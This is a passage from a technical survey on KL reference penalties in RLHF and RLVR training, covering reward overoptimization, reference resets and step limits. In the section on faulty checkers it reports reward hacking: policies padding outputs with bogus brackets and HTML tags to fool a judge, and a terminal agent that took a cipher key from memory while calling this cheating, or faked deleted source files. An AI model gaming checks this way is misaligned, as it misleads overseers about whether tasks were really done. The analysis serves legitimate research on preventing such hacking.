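Maximizing the right-hand side guarantees an improvement whenever the result is positive. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) restates it in the proxy's original units, with a penalty weight of σ√(1 − ρ²), where σ is the proxy's standard deviation. The weight is 0.6σ for a correlation of 0.8 and 0.31σ for 0.95, so it falls as the reward model improves, as it should. The reliability rationale provides little more explicit guidance than this on how strong a penalty should be.

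Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and RLHF, and found that chi-squared penalties were less sensitive to the choice of coefficient than KL penalties and often led to higher true reward. They also argue for comparing the situations two policies end up in, not just their choices in each situation, because a small change in an agent's actions can lead it into very different situations.

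The chi-squared divergence has the opposite fault with long texts. In the earlier example, a harmless change of style could make each of a response's 100 tokens 1.2 times as likely. That change measures 18 nats under KL but 80 million under chi-squared. A penalty that blocks every large ratio also blocks most of the changes training is meant to make, and I suspect this is a large part of why KL has remained the default.

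### Making the rewards more accurate

Another approach is to work on the reward and let the policy move. Gao and colleagues' law gives a rough idea of what fresh labels are worth. If a developer covers a distance d in k equal stages and retrains the reward model before each one, the total gold reward is

k · (d/k) · (a − b·log(d/k)) = d(a − b·log d) + b·d·log k

so the improvement over a single stage is b·d·log k. This assumes that a and b stay the same from stage to stage and that the distances add up, and Gao and colleagues did not test it.

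Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried to get some of this benefit without new labels. Every 100,000 samples, they retrained the reward model on the original comparisons, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy was more likely to write. In principle, this makes the reward model accurate on the current policy's outputs. They also reset the reference policy to the current policy at each stage, reasoning that the corrected model is most reliable near it. On Reddit summaries, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard, a 1-billion-parameter policy trained this way beat the human-written summaries 73.6 percent of the time, compared with 62.9 percent for standard PPO. Tuning β for PPO did not close the gap.

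Most of that improvement may come from moving the reference policy rather than from correcting the reward model. In a test with a single random seed, standard PPO won 59.6 percent of the time. Moving the reference policy while keeping the old reward model raised this to 67.5 percent, and the full method reached 71.7 percent. The correction was also very mild. True importance weights vary so much that the method raises them to the power 0.001, so a pair that had become e¹⁰⁰ times as likely would count at most about 10 percent more than before.

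Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead steer the policy toward regions where the reward model is likely to be right. If true quality changes only gradually between similar answers, then when two nearly identical answers get very different scores, at least one score is wrong. Exploits should therefore tend to lie on narrow peaks of the proxy reward. Their method favors broad peaks by subtracting a multiple of the squared length of the reward's gradient with respect to the network's parameters. To estimate this term, they compute the gradient, nudge the parameters along it and compute the gradient again. This adds little time compared with generating the policy's responses.

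Their proof assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise. Language models don't meet that assumption, so the case for using the method on them is empirical. In one run, the gradient and the reward model's error on the policy's current output fell together. For the main comparison, they tuned each method separately. The table gives win rates in chat, with GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge, and accuracy on grade-school math problems. In the math runs, the reward was a 1.5-billion-parameter model's rating of each answer.

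| Training | Chat, 0.5B policy | Chat, 1.5B | Chat, 3B | Math, 0.5B | Math, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| RL, no penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| RL, KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| RL, gradient penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

The gradient penalty scored best in every column, but the rows above it matter more for the reliability rationale because they show that the KL penalty clearly helped. The unpenalized 1.5-billion-parameter policy nearly stopped solving math problems, even though its judge was given the correct answers. In the 0.5-billion-parameter runs, Ackermann and colleagues found that unpenalized policies exploited the judge by adding surplus brackets and invented HTML tags. In the chat experiments, they stopped every run early according to its win rate, so early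 stopping can't account for the KL penalty's lead of 8.6 points at 3 billion parameters. This conflicts with Gao and colleagues' result and suggests that their warning about hyperparameters was sound. One difference is that these runs made a single update per batch, without PPO's repeated, clipped updates.

Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the gradient penalty can also fail. If a reward model is wrong over a broad region, for instance by scoring longer answers higher everywhere, the method would favor the error.

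The regret-based training of Wang and colleagues adds a bonus to the reward for responses that have a high proxy reward but that the policy seldom writes, so the policy keeps some probability on several good candidates. The bonus grows with the KL from the initial policy. The method thus uses KL to estimate how far to distrust the rewards, but doesn't penalize the policy for it directly. Its gold reward peaked at 1.43, as mentioned earlier, compared with 1.27 for GRPO in the same experiment. Averaging several reward models gave 0.94, and subtracting a penalty for their disagreement gave 1.00, both below plain PPO. None of these runs included a reference penalty, so they don't show whether the method beats a well-tuned one.

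### Equal distances, unequal quality

Wang and colleagues' worst-case and regret methods shared a reward model, a starting policy and information about the likely error. Both reached their best gold reward at nearly the same KL, 33.3 and 32.5 nats, but the regret method's improvement was almost twice as large. A different algorithm can therefore do much better or worse at the same KL, so the single curve on which all of Gao and colleagues' penalized runs fell describes only one algorithm with one reward model.

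Gao and colleagues also saw this when they compared their two methods. RL needed far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same improvement, and it also went further in KL before it overoptimized. An RL policy may still be improving at a distance where best-of-n has passed its peak. The methods looked much more alike when gold reward was plotted against proxy reward, although RL reached a higher peak. Their explanation is that a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds KL without affecting either score, while a small, well-aimed change can matter a great deal.

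Best-of-n also has a protection that its KL doesn't measure, because it can make a response at most n times as likely as before. With n = 60,000, its KL is 10 nats, far above the 0.034 nats of the policy that wrote the response with the 10⁶ error once in 1,000 answers. Best-of-n would still write that response less than once in 10¹³ answers.

A small KL also doesn't keep a policy from exploiting simple flaws. Rafailov and colleagues measured how strongly the change in a response's log probability correlated with its length. The correlation was stronger in smaller models, and at every size it was stronger under tighter KL budgets. A policy that can change only a little apparently uses that change to exploit the easiest feature, and padding an answer doesn't make it look unfamiliar.

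KL measures how much a policy has redistributed its probability, on a logarithmic scale. It doesn't measure the direction of the change, the size of the reward model's rare errors, or which responses the labelers covered. Within a single training setup, these factors stay fixed or change together, so KL is a decent guide to how much the policy has been optimized against the reward model. A developer can use it to compare checkpoints from one run or to hold a run at a chosen point, but finding the right point still requires new labels or some other independent measure of quality.

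## What happened to the penalty when rewards became checkable

For some tasks, a program can measure the quality of every response independently, for example by comparing a math answer with the known solution or running code against a set of tests. Many developers now use such checks as the reward itself, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The spread of RLVR is a rough natural experiment on the reference penalty. If the penalty protects the policy from a fallible reward model, we would expect developers to weaken or drop it once a checker replaces that model, and many did. But responses and training runs also became longer and the tasks changed, so the type of reward isn't the only possible cause.

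### From a learned score to a check

RLVR uses the same training loop as RLHF but gets the score from a different source. As Ackermann and colleagues describe it, a rule-based reward is often the sum of two terms, one for a correct final answer and one for putting that answer in a required format, such as a box, so that the program can find it among the working. Nobody has to collect comparisons or extrapolate from them. A program that compares "12" with the right answer is equally accurate whether or not the reasoning above it resembles the reference policy's, so under the reliability rationale, distance from the reference policy does no harm.

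Proofs, and answers that can be written in many equivalent ways, are harder to check with a rule, so developers often have another language model judge them. That brings back a learned reward, even if the judge is given the correct answer.

With a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, the tilted reference multiplies the odds of a correct response by exp(1/β), which is about 72 billion at β = 0.04. If the reference policy solves a problem once in a million attempts, the tilted reference solves it almost every time. It drops nearly all the wrong responses and keeps the correct ones in their original proportions. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is then 13.8 nats, so the penalty subtracts 0.55 from the reward.

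A real network can't drop wrong responses without also changing its style, and small shifts add up over a long response. At an average of 0.01 nats per token, the KL divergence is about half a nat for a 48-token summary but 100 nats for a 10,000-token solution. With β = 0.04, the penalty for those 100 nats is 4, four times the reward for a correct answer. With β = 0.001, it is 0.1. A coefficient that suits summaries can therefore be too large for long reasoning, however reliable the reward is.

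### What developers did, and their reasons

The DeepSeekMath paper (2024) introduced GRPO with a KL penalty coefficient of 0.04 and rewards from a learned model. For DeepSeek-R1 (2025), DeepSeek trained reasoning with rule-based rewards and set the coefficient to 0.001. A later stage added learned preference rewards, but only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because the team had found that longer training on them led to reward hacking.

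DAPO (2025), an open recipe for training reasoning models, removed the penalty as unnecessary, because a model may move far from its starting point as it learns to produce long chains of reasoning. Ackermann and colleagues list GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 among the projects that dropped the penalty when training with rule-based rewards. They attribute the trend to the penalty slowing training and perhaps not improving the result. DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) varied the penalty's strength by domain, after finding that a weak penalty or none could work better for mathematics.

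Recipes for training agents, which use tools over many steps, went further. RLHF Book reports that GLM-5 (2026) removed the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement", and that Moonshot AI's Kimi models have used neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy from *Kimi K2* (2025) to *Kimi K3* (2026). Lambert's explanation for the wider change, which is close to the reliability rationale, is that verifiable rewards are much less prone to overoptimization than reward models, so the penalty is less necessary.

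Kimi's training is hard to square with that explanation, because Moonshot doesn't rely on checkers alone. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a rule-based reward for reasoning and agent tasks with verifiable solutions. For general-purpose tasks, a generative reward model, a language model acting as a judge, grades qualities such as helpfulness, level of detail and the appearance of the output. Both kinds of reward feed the same objective, which limits change only from the policy that generated the latest batch. If a fallible reward were enough to make the reference penalty necessary, Moonshot should have kept the penalty for general-purpose tasks. It instead guards against reward hacking by grading with several alternative rubrics, so it shares the reliability rationale's concern about fallible rewards without using the reference penalty, the rationale's usual remedy.

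### A penalty that steadied training and lowered reward

Only one of the agent recipes, *TMAX* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026), comes with a direct account of trying the penalty and rejecting it. The team trained open models to complete tasks in a computer terminal. They generated 14,600 tasks, each with its own test of the result, and trained Qwen 3.5 9B on them for up to 500 steps, with up to 64 tool calls and about 65,000 tokens per attempt. The model's score on Terminal-Bench Lite, a benchmark of such tasks, rose from 41.9 to 57.2 percent.

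In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, training was unstable, and runs often collapsed after about 300 steps. A small KL penalty made the collapses less severe, but overall reward was lower than without it, so their final recipe sets the penalty coefficient β to zero. They don't report the nonzero coefficient they tried or the size of either effect.

They trace much of the instability to numerical mismatch. One program generates the responses and another computes the updates, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. Long interactions made matters worse. In pilot experiments the instability was absent with fewer than 5 turns and grew after 10. Three other measures helped:

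- computing the network's last layer at higher numerical precision
- replacing GRPO with DPPO, which adds a different step limit
- sampling 32 attempts per task instead of 8

In a later version of the comparison, the total batch size was fixed, so the larger groups helped by giving a better estimate of each task's average reward, not by adding data.

None of this has much to do with a fallible reward. The penalty was damping errors in the updates, as the trust-region rationale predicts, and Ivison and colleagues could get stability from other settings with less of a drawback. But a trust region around the starting model was evidently poorly suited to this, because the mismatch is between the policy that wrote the responses and the policy being trained, and the starting model is neither.

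A penalty can also hurt when rewards are 0 or 1. If all 32 attempts at a task fail, or all succeed, every advantage is zero and only the penalty moves the policy. *RAGEN-2*, a study of RL for agents, finds that the task gradient also weakens when rewards vary only a little, and regularization terms then dominate. It links this to "template collapse", in which a model's reasoning looks varied but hardly depends on the input. Ivison and colleagues' recipe filters out groups in which every attempt earns the same reward, which removes the zero-advantage case.

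### Memory, exploration and longer runs

The memory and compute that a penalty requires might explain the change without any of the three rationales. A penalty requires a second, frozen copy of the model, which must score every token the policy writes. *Kimi K3* has 2.8 trillion parameters, so a frozen copy stored at two bytes per parameter would take 5.6 terabytes, or the memory of 70 processors with 80 gigabytes each.

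The saving is real, but it's unlikely to be the main reason developers dropped the penalty. The reasons they give concern learning speed and reward. DeepSeek kept a penalty in some domains for the 685-billion-parameter V3.2, where the saving would be larger, while Ivison and colleagues dropped it for a 9-billion-parameter model. Some developers also run extra models when they expect a benefit. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two NVIDIA models, describes a stage after RL that runs several specialist models on separate groups of processors just to score what the main model writes.

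The wish to explore is a better explanation, and it's close to the reason in the DAPO paper. The starting model may rarely show long reasoning, so a penalty for moving away from that model also discourages learning to reason at length. Longer training adds to the problem because, with a positive β, the penalty still applies to all the distance an improving run has already covered, whereas a step limit restricts only the latest update. Both explanations would apply even if checkers were no more reliable than reward models, so the timing of the change can't distinguish them from the reliability rationale.

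DeepSeek-V3.2 offers a slightly cleaner comparison because its penalty varied among domains within one project. The penalty was least necessary in mathematics, where answers are easiest to check. But mathematics also tends to require long reasoning, so even this comparison can't separate the two explanations.

### When the checker is wrong

A task can be called "verifiable" even when its check precisely measures the wrong thing. Ivison and colleagues later had GPT-5.6 Sol audit their original tasks. It classified 76.4 percent as having tests too weak to establish that the model had completed the task, another 10.9 percent as leaking the answer or the tests, and only 7.7 percent as clean. These are one model's judgments under a demanding standard.

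The unpenalized policy trained on the uncorrected tasks still learned useful skills. Its score with the same tools rose from 44.0 to 53.5 percent on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and its score on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 73.3 to 91.1 percent. So most of the weak tests did not lead to exploits serious enough to spoil the training. A light check of the finished agent's work found two clear cases of cheating. When asked to break a cipher, the agent imported the secret key from the program's memory, described this as cheating in its reasoning, and submitted the result anyway. In another task, it accidentally deleted the source documents, created placeholders with the same names, and wrote the expected summary by hand. Both attempts scored zero on the benchmark's tests. Ivison and colleagues didn't look for such behavior in a penalized run, so the cases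 don't show whether a penalty would have prevented it.

Ackermann and colleagues did make that comparison, using a language model as the checker. In the judged math runs described earlier, policies solved more problems with a KL penalty than without one, and one unpenalized policy nearly stopped solving them. This is the strongest available evidence that the penalty still offers protection when a policy can fool the checker. They also report that, with a purely rule-based reward, policies can focus too much on the format term, which is easier to earn than the correctness term. Their gradient penalty reduced this problem.

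### Keeping earlier skills

A developer with a perfect checker might still want the penalty to preserve a model's other skills. A math checker doesn't reward writing code or following instructions, so training on mathematics could erode those abilities. Jaques and colleagues used their penalty for a similar reason, to keep what a network had learned from real songs.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal tested how much models forget when trained with RL and no KL penalty in *RL's Razor* (2025). They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. For each task they trained dozens of models with GRPO and a right-or-wrong reward, and dozens more with supervised fine-tuning, and measured performance on unrelated benchmarks. As accuracy on the new task rose, the RL models kept nearly all of their earlier performance,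 while the supervised models lost a good deal of theirs, most sharply in mathematics.

To find out why, they built a small version of the problem that they could train to convergence. They taught a network to label handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone. In this second stage, any even label counted as correct for an even digit and any odd label for an odd one, so many different policies could be perfect. Forgetting, measured on the clothing, followed a single curve when plotted against the forward divergence KL(π_ref‖π) on the digits, whichever training method was used. The curve explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting. The reverse divergence, which the reference penalty uses, explained 93 percent, and measures of how far the network's weights had moved explained between 34 and 58 percent. In the language models, the forward divergence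 explained 71 percent.

Shenfeld and colleagues then found the perfect labeling closest to the original network and used it for supervised training. The resulting network forgot even less than the one trained with RL. They also compared four methods on language models and found that sampling from the current policy mattered, while training on wrong answers as well as right ones made no real difference. RL's advantage therefore seems to come from ending up closer to the starting model.

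A theorem in the paper explains why in an idealized case. Suppose the reference policy answers a question correctly 10 percent of the time, using method X in 9 percent of its responses and method Y in 1 percent. The nearest policy that is always correct uses X 90 percent of the time and Y 10 percent, at a reverse KL of ln 10, or 2.3 nats. Keeping only the correct samples gives this policy, and Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training with a right-or-wrong reward converges to it under certain conditions. Supervised training on demonstrations that all use Y ends 4.6 nats from the reference. The tilted reference also converges to the 90–10 policy as β approaches zero, so in this ideal case training with no penalty and training with a vanishing penalty reach the same policy. One of the conditions, which real networks don't satisfy, is that the model can represent any mixture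 of two policies it can represent individually.

Shenfeld and colleagues show that RL stays closer to the starting model than supervised training does at the same accuracy. RL can still move far in absolute terms, so this finding is consistent with DAPO's reason for dropping the penalty, that reasoning models move far from their starting point. Shenfeld and colleagues caution that they tested models of moderate size and can't say why a larger shift on the new task damages old skills. They also didn't study RL on samples from outdated versions of the policy. Ivison and colleagues' agents trained on samples up to four steps old, so the result may not carry over fully to recipes like theirs, though the gains in mathematics and bug fixing show no sign of broad forgetting.

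The case for using a penalty to retain skills is therefore mixed. If forgetting increases with KL, keeping KL low should preserve skills, but RL with a checker already provides some of that protection. A penalty was also not always enough. InstructGPT's training included one, but according to RLHF Book, OpenAI still had to mix in training on ordinary text to repair losses on standard language benchmarks.

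Some newer recipes handle the problem after RL. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), the developers train one expert for reasoning and agent tasks and another for helpfulness, safety and conversation, then train a single student on its own responses to minimize the reverse KL from whichever expert suits the task. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* uses a similar method with four specialists and reserves 10 percent of the mix for a "self-anchor". Its scores on some benchmarks peaked within a few steps and then declined, so merging skills this way can also cause forgetting. In both recipes, closeness to a fixed model becomes the objective of a separate stage, and that model has already learned the skill.

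### How far the record supports each rationale

The reliability rationale predicted the direction of the change, and it explains why developers could remove the penalty from math and code training without the failures seen with reward models. The judged math runs also support it, since the penalty became useful again when the checker could be fooled. This support is moderate because response length and the wish to explore changed along with the reward. Moonshot also used learned judges without a reference penalty, so a fallible reward doesn't always require one.

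The best evidence for the trust-region rationale comes from the terminal agents, where the penalty reduced collapse and other ways of stabilizing the updates could replace it. Agent recipes more generally have dropped the reference penalty but kept their step limits, which makes sense if training needs control over each update. This supports having some trust region but counts against centering it on the starting model.

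The record provides the least evidence about the Bayesian rationale. Under that rationale, a coefficient of 0.001 is appropriate for a nearly certain check, and in the ideal case even a coefficient of zero leads to the same posterior. Its distinctive prediction is that the correct answers should keep the reference policy's proportions, but rising accuracy doesn't show whether they do. The developers' reasons don't support the rationale either, because they removed the penalty to learn faster or to move further from the starting model, and none of them describes that model as a prior worth preserving.

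## Should distance be measured from the starting model or a recent one?

A reference reset replaces the reference policy with the current one partway through training. The trust-region rationale supports resets because a trust region should move with the policy, but the Bayesian rationale does not, because a prior should stay fixed until there is new evidence.

### What a reset does to the optimum

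Suppose that training converges fully before each reset. The first round ends at the tilted reference,

π₁ ∝ π_ref · exp(r/β)

The second round uses π₁ as its reference, so it ends at

π₂ ∝ π₁ · exp(r/β) ∝ π_ref · exp(2r/β)

Each further round adds another r/β to the exponent. After k rounds the policy is

π_k = π_ref · exp(k·r/β) / Z

which is also the optimum of a single run with the original reference and a coefficient of β/k. Four rounds at β = 0.1 therefore end at the same policy as one run at 0.025.

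The two routes penalize different distances. In the three-response example, two rounds at β = 1 end at a policy that produces C 89 percent of the time. That policy is 2.37 nats from the original reference and 0.49 nats from the first round's policy, and the second round penalizes only the smaller distance.

Resets can therefore test whether the training path matters. If only the optimum matters, k rounds at β, with the reference model reset between rounds, should score exactly as well as one run at β/k on both the proxy and gold rewards. If the scores differ, the path matters, and at least one of the runs stopped short of the optimum they share.

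### Resets against a smaller coefficient

In ProRL, a 2025 recipe for long RL runs on reasoning tasks, NVIDIA researchers reset the reference when the reward stagnated. They reported that a penalty measured from a fixed reference could come to dominate the objective and slow the policy's progress. If resets help only by preventing this, a smaller β should work just as well.

In their 2026 paper on gradient regularization, Ackermann and colleagues tested this on Reddit summaries. They used an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxy reward models on about 278,000 comparisons it had labeled. They then trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy with β = 0.3, resetting the reference every 200 steps, and compared it with a policy trained with β = 0.06 and a fixed reference. After 1,200 steps the proxy rewards were similar, but the gold reward was clearly higher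 with resets. Those 1,200 steps make six rounds, which correspond to β = 0.05 rather than 0.06, but the mismatch hardly matters because none of their fixed-reference runs with β from 0.03 to 0.08 matched the run with resets.

They also tried lowering β during training, using β/i in round i and keeping the original model as the reference. If every round converged, this schedule and the resets would have the same optimum at the end of each round. The schedule did better than a constant β but worse than the resets.

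The table gives win rates against human-written summaries, with the gold reward model as the judge.

| Policy | Before RL | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO, resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gains to what happens late in each round. After a reset, the gradient spiked and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward leveled off, both the gradient and the reward model's error on the policy's current responses shrank. They infer that the policy had settled on a broad peak of the proxy reward, where scores are more trustworthy. The next round starts from that region, and the new reference holds the policy near it. Lowering β only weakens the pull toward the original model and does nothing to keep the policy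 in that region. This is also why they kept training after the reward had stagnated, when ProRL would have reset. Longer rounds generally gave a higher gold reward at the same KL, though at 400 steps per round the runs required too much compute.

I find the summarization result convincing evidence that the route matters, but less convincing evidence for this mechanism. These runs used GRPO's biased version of the penalty, so k rounds at β are only approximately equivalent to one run at β/k.

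The gains also didn't carry over reliably to chat. Resets beat a fixed reference by 0.5 points at 0.5 billion parameters, but trailed it by 0.5 points at 1.5 billion and by 3.6 at 3 billion. Ackermann and colleagues ran the whole 1.5-billion-parameter pipeline three times, and resets beat the fixed reference only in the run with the most accurate reward model, by 42.4 percent to 38.5 percent. If resets mainly guarded against reward-model errors, we would expect them to help most when the reward model is least accurate.

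In Ackermann and colleagues' earlier paper, on correcting the reward model, most of the improvement over standard PPO came from moving the reference while keeping the original reward model, a variant they called "PPO + New KL". Their full method also restarted the optimizer and PPO's value function, which predicts how much reward to expect, at each stage, so the restarts could have caused the gain. But a control run with only those restarts had a win rate of 60.0 percent, barely above standard PPO and well below the 67.5 percent for New KL, which suggests the gain came from moving the reference. However, they ran each variant only once, and they compared their sweep over β with the full method, so it doesn't show whether a smaller β could do as well as New KL alone. They moved the reference because the corrected reward model is accurate near the current policy, which can't explain a gain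 with the uncorrected one.

### A benefit that needs no reward error

In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give a reason for resets that would apply even if the reward were perfect. They show that policy-gradient training can make the best response rarer while the average reward rises, even without sampling noise.

For example, suppose a policy writes A 35 percent of the time, B 60 percent and C 5 percent, with rewards of 0, 1 and 1.1. The average reward is 0.655. In the simplest kind of policy, which has one adjustable number per response, a gradient step changes each number in proportion to the response's probability times its advantage (its reward minus the average). This product is 0.60 × 0.345, or 0.207, for B and 0.05 × 0.445, or 0.022, for C. After renormalization, C becomes less likely even though it has the highest reward. An exact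 round of penalized training would instead multiply each probability by exp(r/β) before renormalizing, so C would become more likely relative to both A and B.

Huang and colleagues call this coverage collapse. They construct a problem in which the starting model gives the best response at least one time in six, yet the number of training steps needed to come within ε of the best reward grows exponentially in 1/√ε. A penalty toward the starting model doesn't fix this, because the penalty must be weak for the policy to reach a high reward, and a weak penalty has little effect until the probability of the best response is almost zero.

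With resets, each round can use a strong penalty, because the improvements from successive rounds add up. The strong penalty keeps the policy close to each round's target, so ordinary gradient steps can reach it. For one such algorithm, the number of steps provably grows roughly as 1/ε³. The proofs assume a network that adjusts only the weights on fixed features, and the bad case was constructed to show the problem, so it's unclear how often real runs suffer from it.

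The theory supports the trust-region rationale, but it doesn't explain the summarization results. Coverage collapse limits the proxy reward, which training optimizes. However, the policy trained with resets at β = 0.3 and the one trained without them at β = 0.06 had similar proxy rewards and different gold rewards.

### When a recent reference is not enough

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, used a recent reference in a harder test. They first trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with checkable answers and no reference penalty. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising, but accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition peaked and then fell. They then resumed training from the best checkpoint, at step 140, using it as the reference.

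With β at 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, the penalty only delayed the decline. With β at 1, the policy was stable but stopped improving. Using the original base model as the reference led to rapid deterioration. A recent, good reference therefore worked better than the starting model, but none of the coefficients tested gave lasting improvement.

They argue that the reverse KL doesn't protect variety. When they raised β, the reverse KL from the reference fell sharply, but the forward KL, which grows when the policy drops responses the reference would give, fell much more slowly. Their method adds a correct answer sampled from the reference policy to each group of training responses and optimizes a mixture of the two policies. After 200 more steps, the AIME 2024 score rose from 37.1 to 43.0 percent. They chose checkpoints by that score, so the rise from 15.2 to 18.1 percent on AIME 2025 is a fairer measure.

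With this method, resetting the reference model every 80 to 160 steps led to higher accuracy than never resetting it. But the reference model supplies examples and is part of the mixture, and the method has no KL penalty, so this isn't direct evidence about which model a KL penalty should measure distance from.

The starting model can also provide guidance that moves with the policy. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2026) uses the frozen starting model to lightly edit each of the policy's responses, and the policy learns from the edited version only if it earns a higher reward than the original. When a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on dialogue and programming, PPO with a fixed KL penalty leveled off and PPO without one eventually collapsed, but PPO with the edits kept improving. So the starting model's knowledge of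 ordinary text can still help a policy that has moved away from it, without a penalty for leaving its distribution.

### Limits measured from the sampling policy

Step limits measure distance from the policy that wrote the current batch, which is the most recent reference available. Gao, Schulman and Hilton noticed that PPO's implicit penalty on recent change also slowed the growth of KL from the initial policy. This implicit penalty seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit reference penalty, and they said they didn't know why. Resets show a similar advantage for measuring from a recent policy, but the reset experiments with GRPO made only one update per batch, so they didn't test PPO's clipping.

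Several step limits from 2025 and 2026 change what counts as a large step. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that PPO's clipping depends only on the probability ratio of the sampled token. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100 and PPO clips it, although only about 1 percent of the probability has moved. If a common token falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.81, within the usual limits, although 19 percent has moved. Clipping is therefore too strict with rare tokens, which are often the exploratory ones, and too lenient with common ones.

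Their replacement, DPPO, estimates how far the whole next-token distribution has moved from the sampling policy's. The simplest version treats the vocabulary as two outcomes, the sampled token and everything else, so the estimate is the change in that token's probability. With a threshold of 0.1, for example, the first change above would pass and the second would not. DPPO drops a token's update only if the estimate exceeds the threshold and the update would move the policy further away, so it keeps updates that bring the policy back. It still determines the direction from the sampled token's ratio. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) replaces that check with a test based on the divergence itself. DPPO is the step limit that helped stabilize Ivison and colleagues' terminal agents.

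IcePop addresses the numerical mismatch between the program that generates responses and the one that computes updates, which also affected those agents. It takes the ratio of the two programs' probabilities for each token and ignores tokens whose ratio falls outside a fixed interval. *Every Step Evolves* (2025), a report on the trillion-parameter Ring-1T, used an interval of 0.5 to 5 in a preliminary test on a smaller model. On Ring-1T, plain GRPO became unstable as the mismatch and the gradients grew quickly, and IcePop largely fixed this. The *GLM-5* (2026) recipe, which dropped the KL penalty, also uses IcePop. PPO's clipping can be used alongside IcePop, as in the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), because clipping handles the change made by training and IcePop handles the mismatch between programs.

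Moonshot's Kimi models use a recent reference differently. Kimi K1.5 and K2 train the policy so that β times the log ratio between its new and old probabilities for a response matches the response's reward minus the average reward. With β = 10, a response that scores 1 above average should become about 10 percent more likely. The old policy is the one that generated the batch, so, as Huang, Jiang and colleagues point out, this amounts to a penalized objective whose reference is reset at every batch. Kimi K2.5 also discards the gradient for any token whose log ratio falls outside a set interval, whether the update would raise or lower that token's probability.

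Drift from the sampling policy is the pressing problem in long agent runs. Developers often generate many attempts in parallel and update the policy as the attempts finish. *RTPO* (2026) describes how short attempts finish first and change the policy while long ones are still running, so the long ones end up as samples from an outdated policy. The exact correction multiplies the probability ratios of all the tokens in an attempt. This product makes training very noisy, and clipping each token's ratio separately doesn't approximate it.

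Qi and colleagues' version of the TRPO guarantee is similarly sensitive to response length. For a response of T tokens, the possible error in the predicted improvement grows with T(T − 1) times the square of the largest shift at any token. A response ten times as long therefore needs shifts about a tenth as large for the same guarantee. A penalty measured from the starting model can't enforce this limit, because a policy can stay at a constant distance from that model while moving quickly away from the model that generated its training data.

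### What path dependence means for the three rationales

The reset experiments are awkward for the Bayesian rationale. Resetting without new evidence should count the same rewards twice, which is equivalent to choosing a smaller β. A defender can accept the smaller β and treat resets as a better way to reach the same posterior, since approaching a sharp distribution through a series of less sharp ones is a standard technique in statistics. This defense is testable, because the reset policy should then be closer to the tilted reference for β/k than the single run is. Ackermann and colleagues compared rewards, which can't settle whether it is. Under this defense, the original prior also plays no part in determining whether a particular intermediate policy makes a good reference.

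For the reliability rationale, the results are evidence against measuring safety by distance from the starting model, because policies trained with resets had higher gold rewards than fixed-reference policies at the same KL from the initial model. The rationale still holds if the aim is to stay near text that the reward model scores accurately, even if that text is far from the starting model's. Ackermann and colleagues' explanation has this form, and the falling error within each round supports it. But the starting model was a convenient reference because the labelers had judged text like its own. They may not have judged text like a later policy's, and resetting to a policy that already exploits the reward model would keep training near the exploit. The developer therefore needs fresh labels or some other check before each reset.

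The trust-region rationale best accounts for the choice of reference. It allows the reference to move, explains why limiting change at each stage could help even with a perfect reward, and fits the agent recipes that limit change only from the sampling policy. It doesn't predict that two policies with the same proxy reward will differ in quality, which is the most striking result of the reset experiments. Measuring from a recent model also doesn't guarantee stability, as the *ARMOR* runs with β up to 0.1 showed. Even when a trust region makes each step dependable, the steps can still lead toward answers that score well in training but fail elsewhere.

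## Do trained models match the Bayesian posterior?

At least some of the runs in the reset experiments stopped short of the tilted reference. This matters most for the Bayesian rationale, because the equivalence with Bayesian inference is exact for the policy that maximizes the penalized objective, and training may not find that policy. The equivalence also doesn't guarantee that the policy is desirable at the values of β in use.

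### What a small advantage turns into

If one response scores 0.1 higher than another, the Bradley–Terry model implies that people prefer it about 52.5 percent of the time. The tilted reference multiplies the higher-scoring response's odds against the other by exp(0.1/β). The last column of this table treats 1/β, as before, as the number of people who independently pick the same response.

| β | Odds multiplier | People who all agree |
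|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 148 | 50 |
| 0.001 | e¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁴³ | 1,000 |

Only the first row resembles the preferences the labelers expressed. If 1,000 people chose between these two responses, they would split about 525 to 475.

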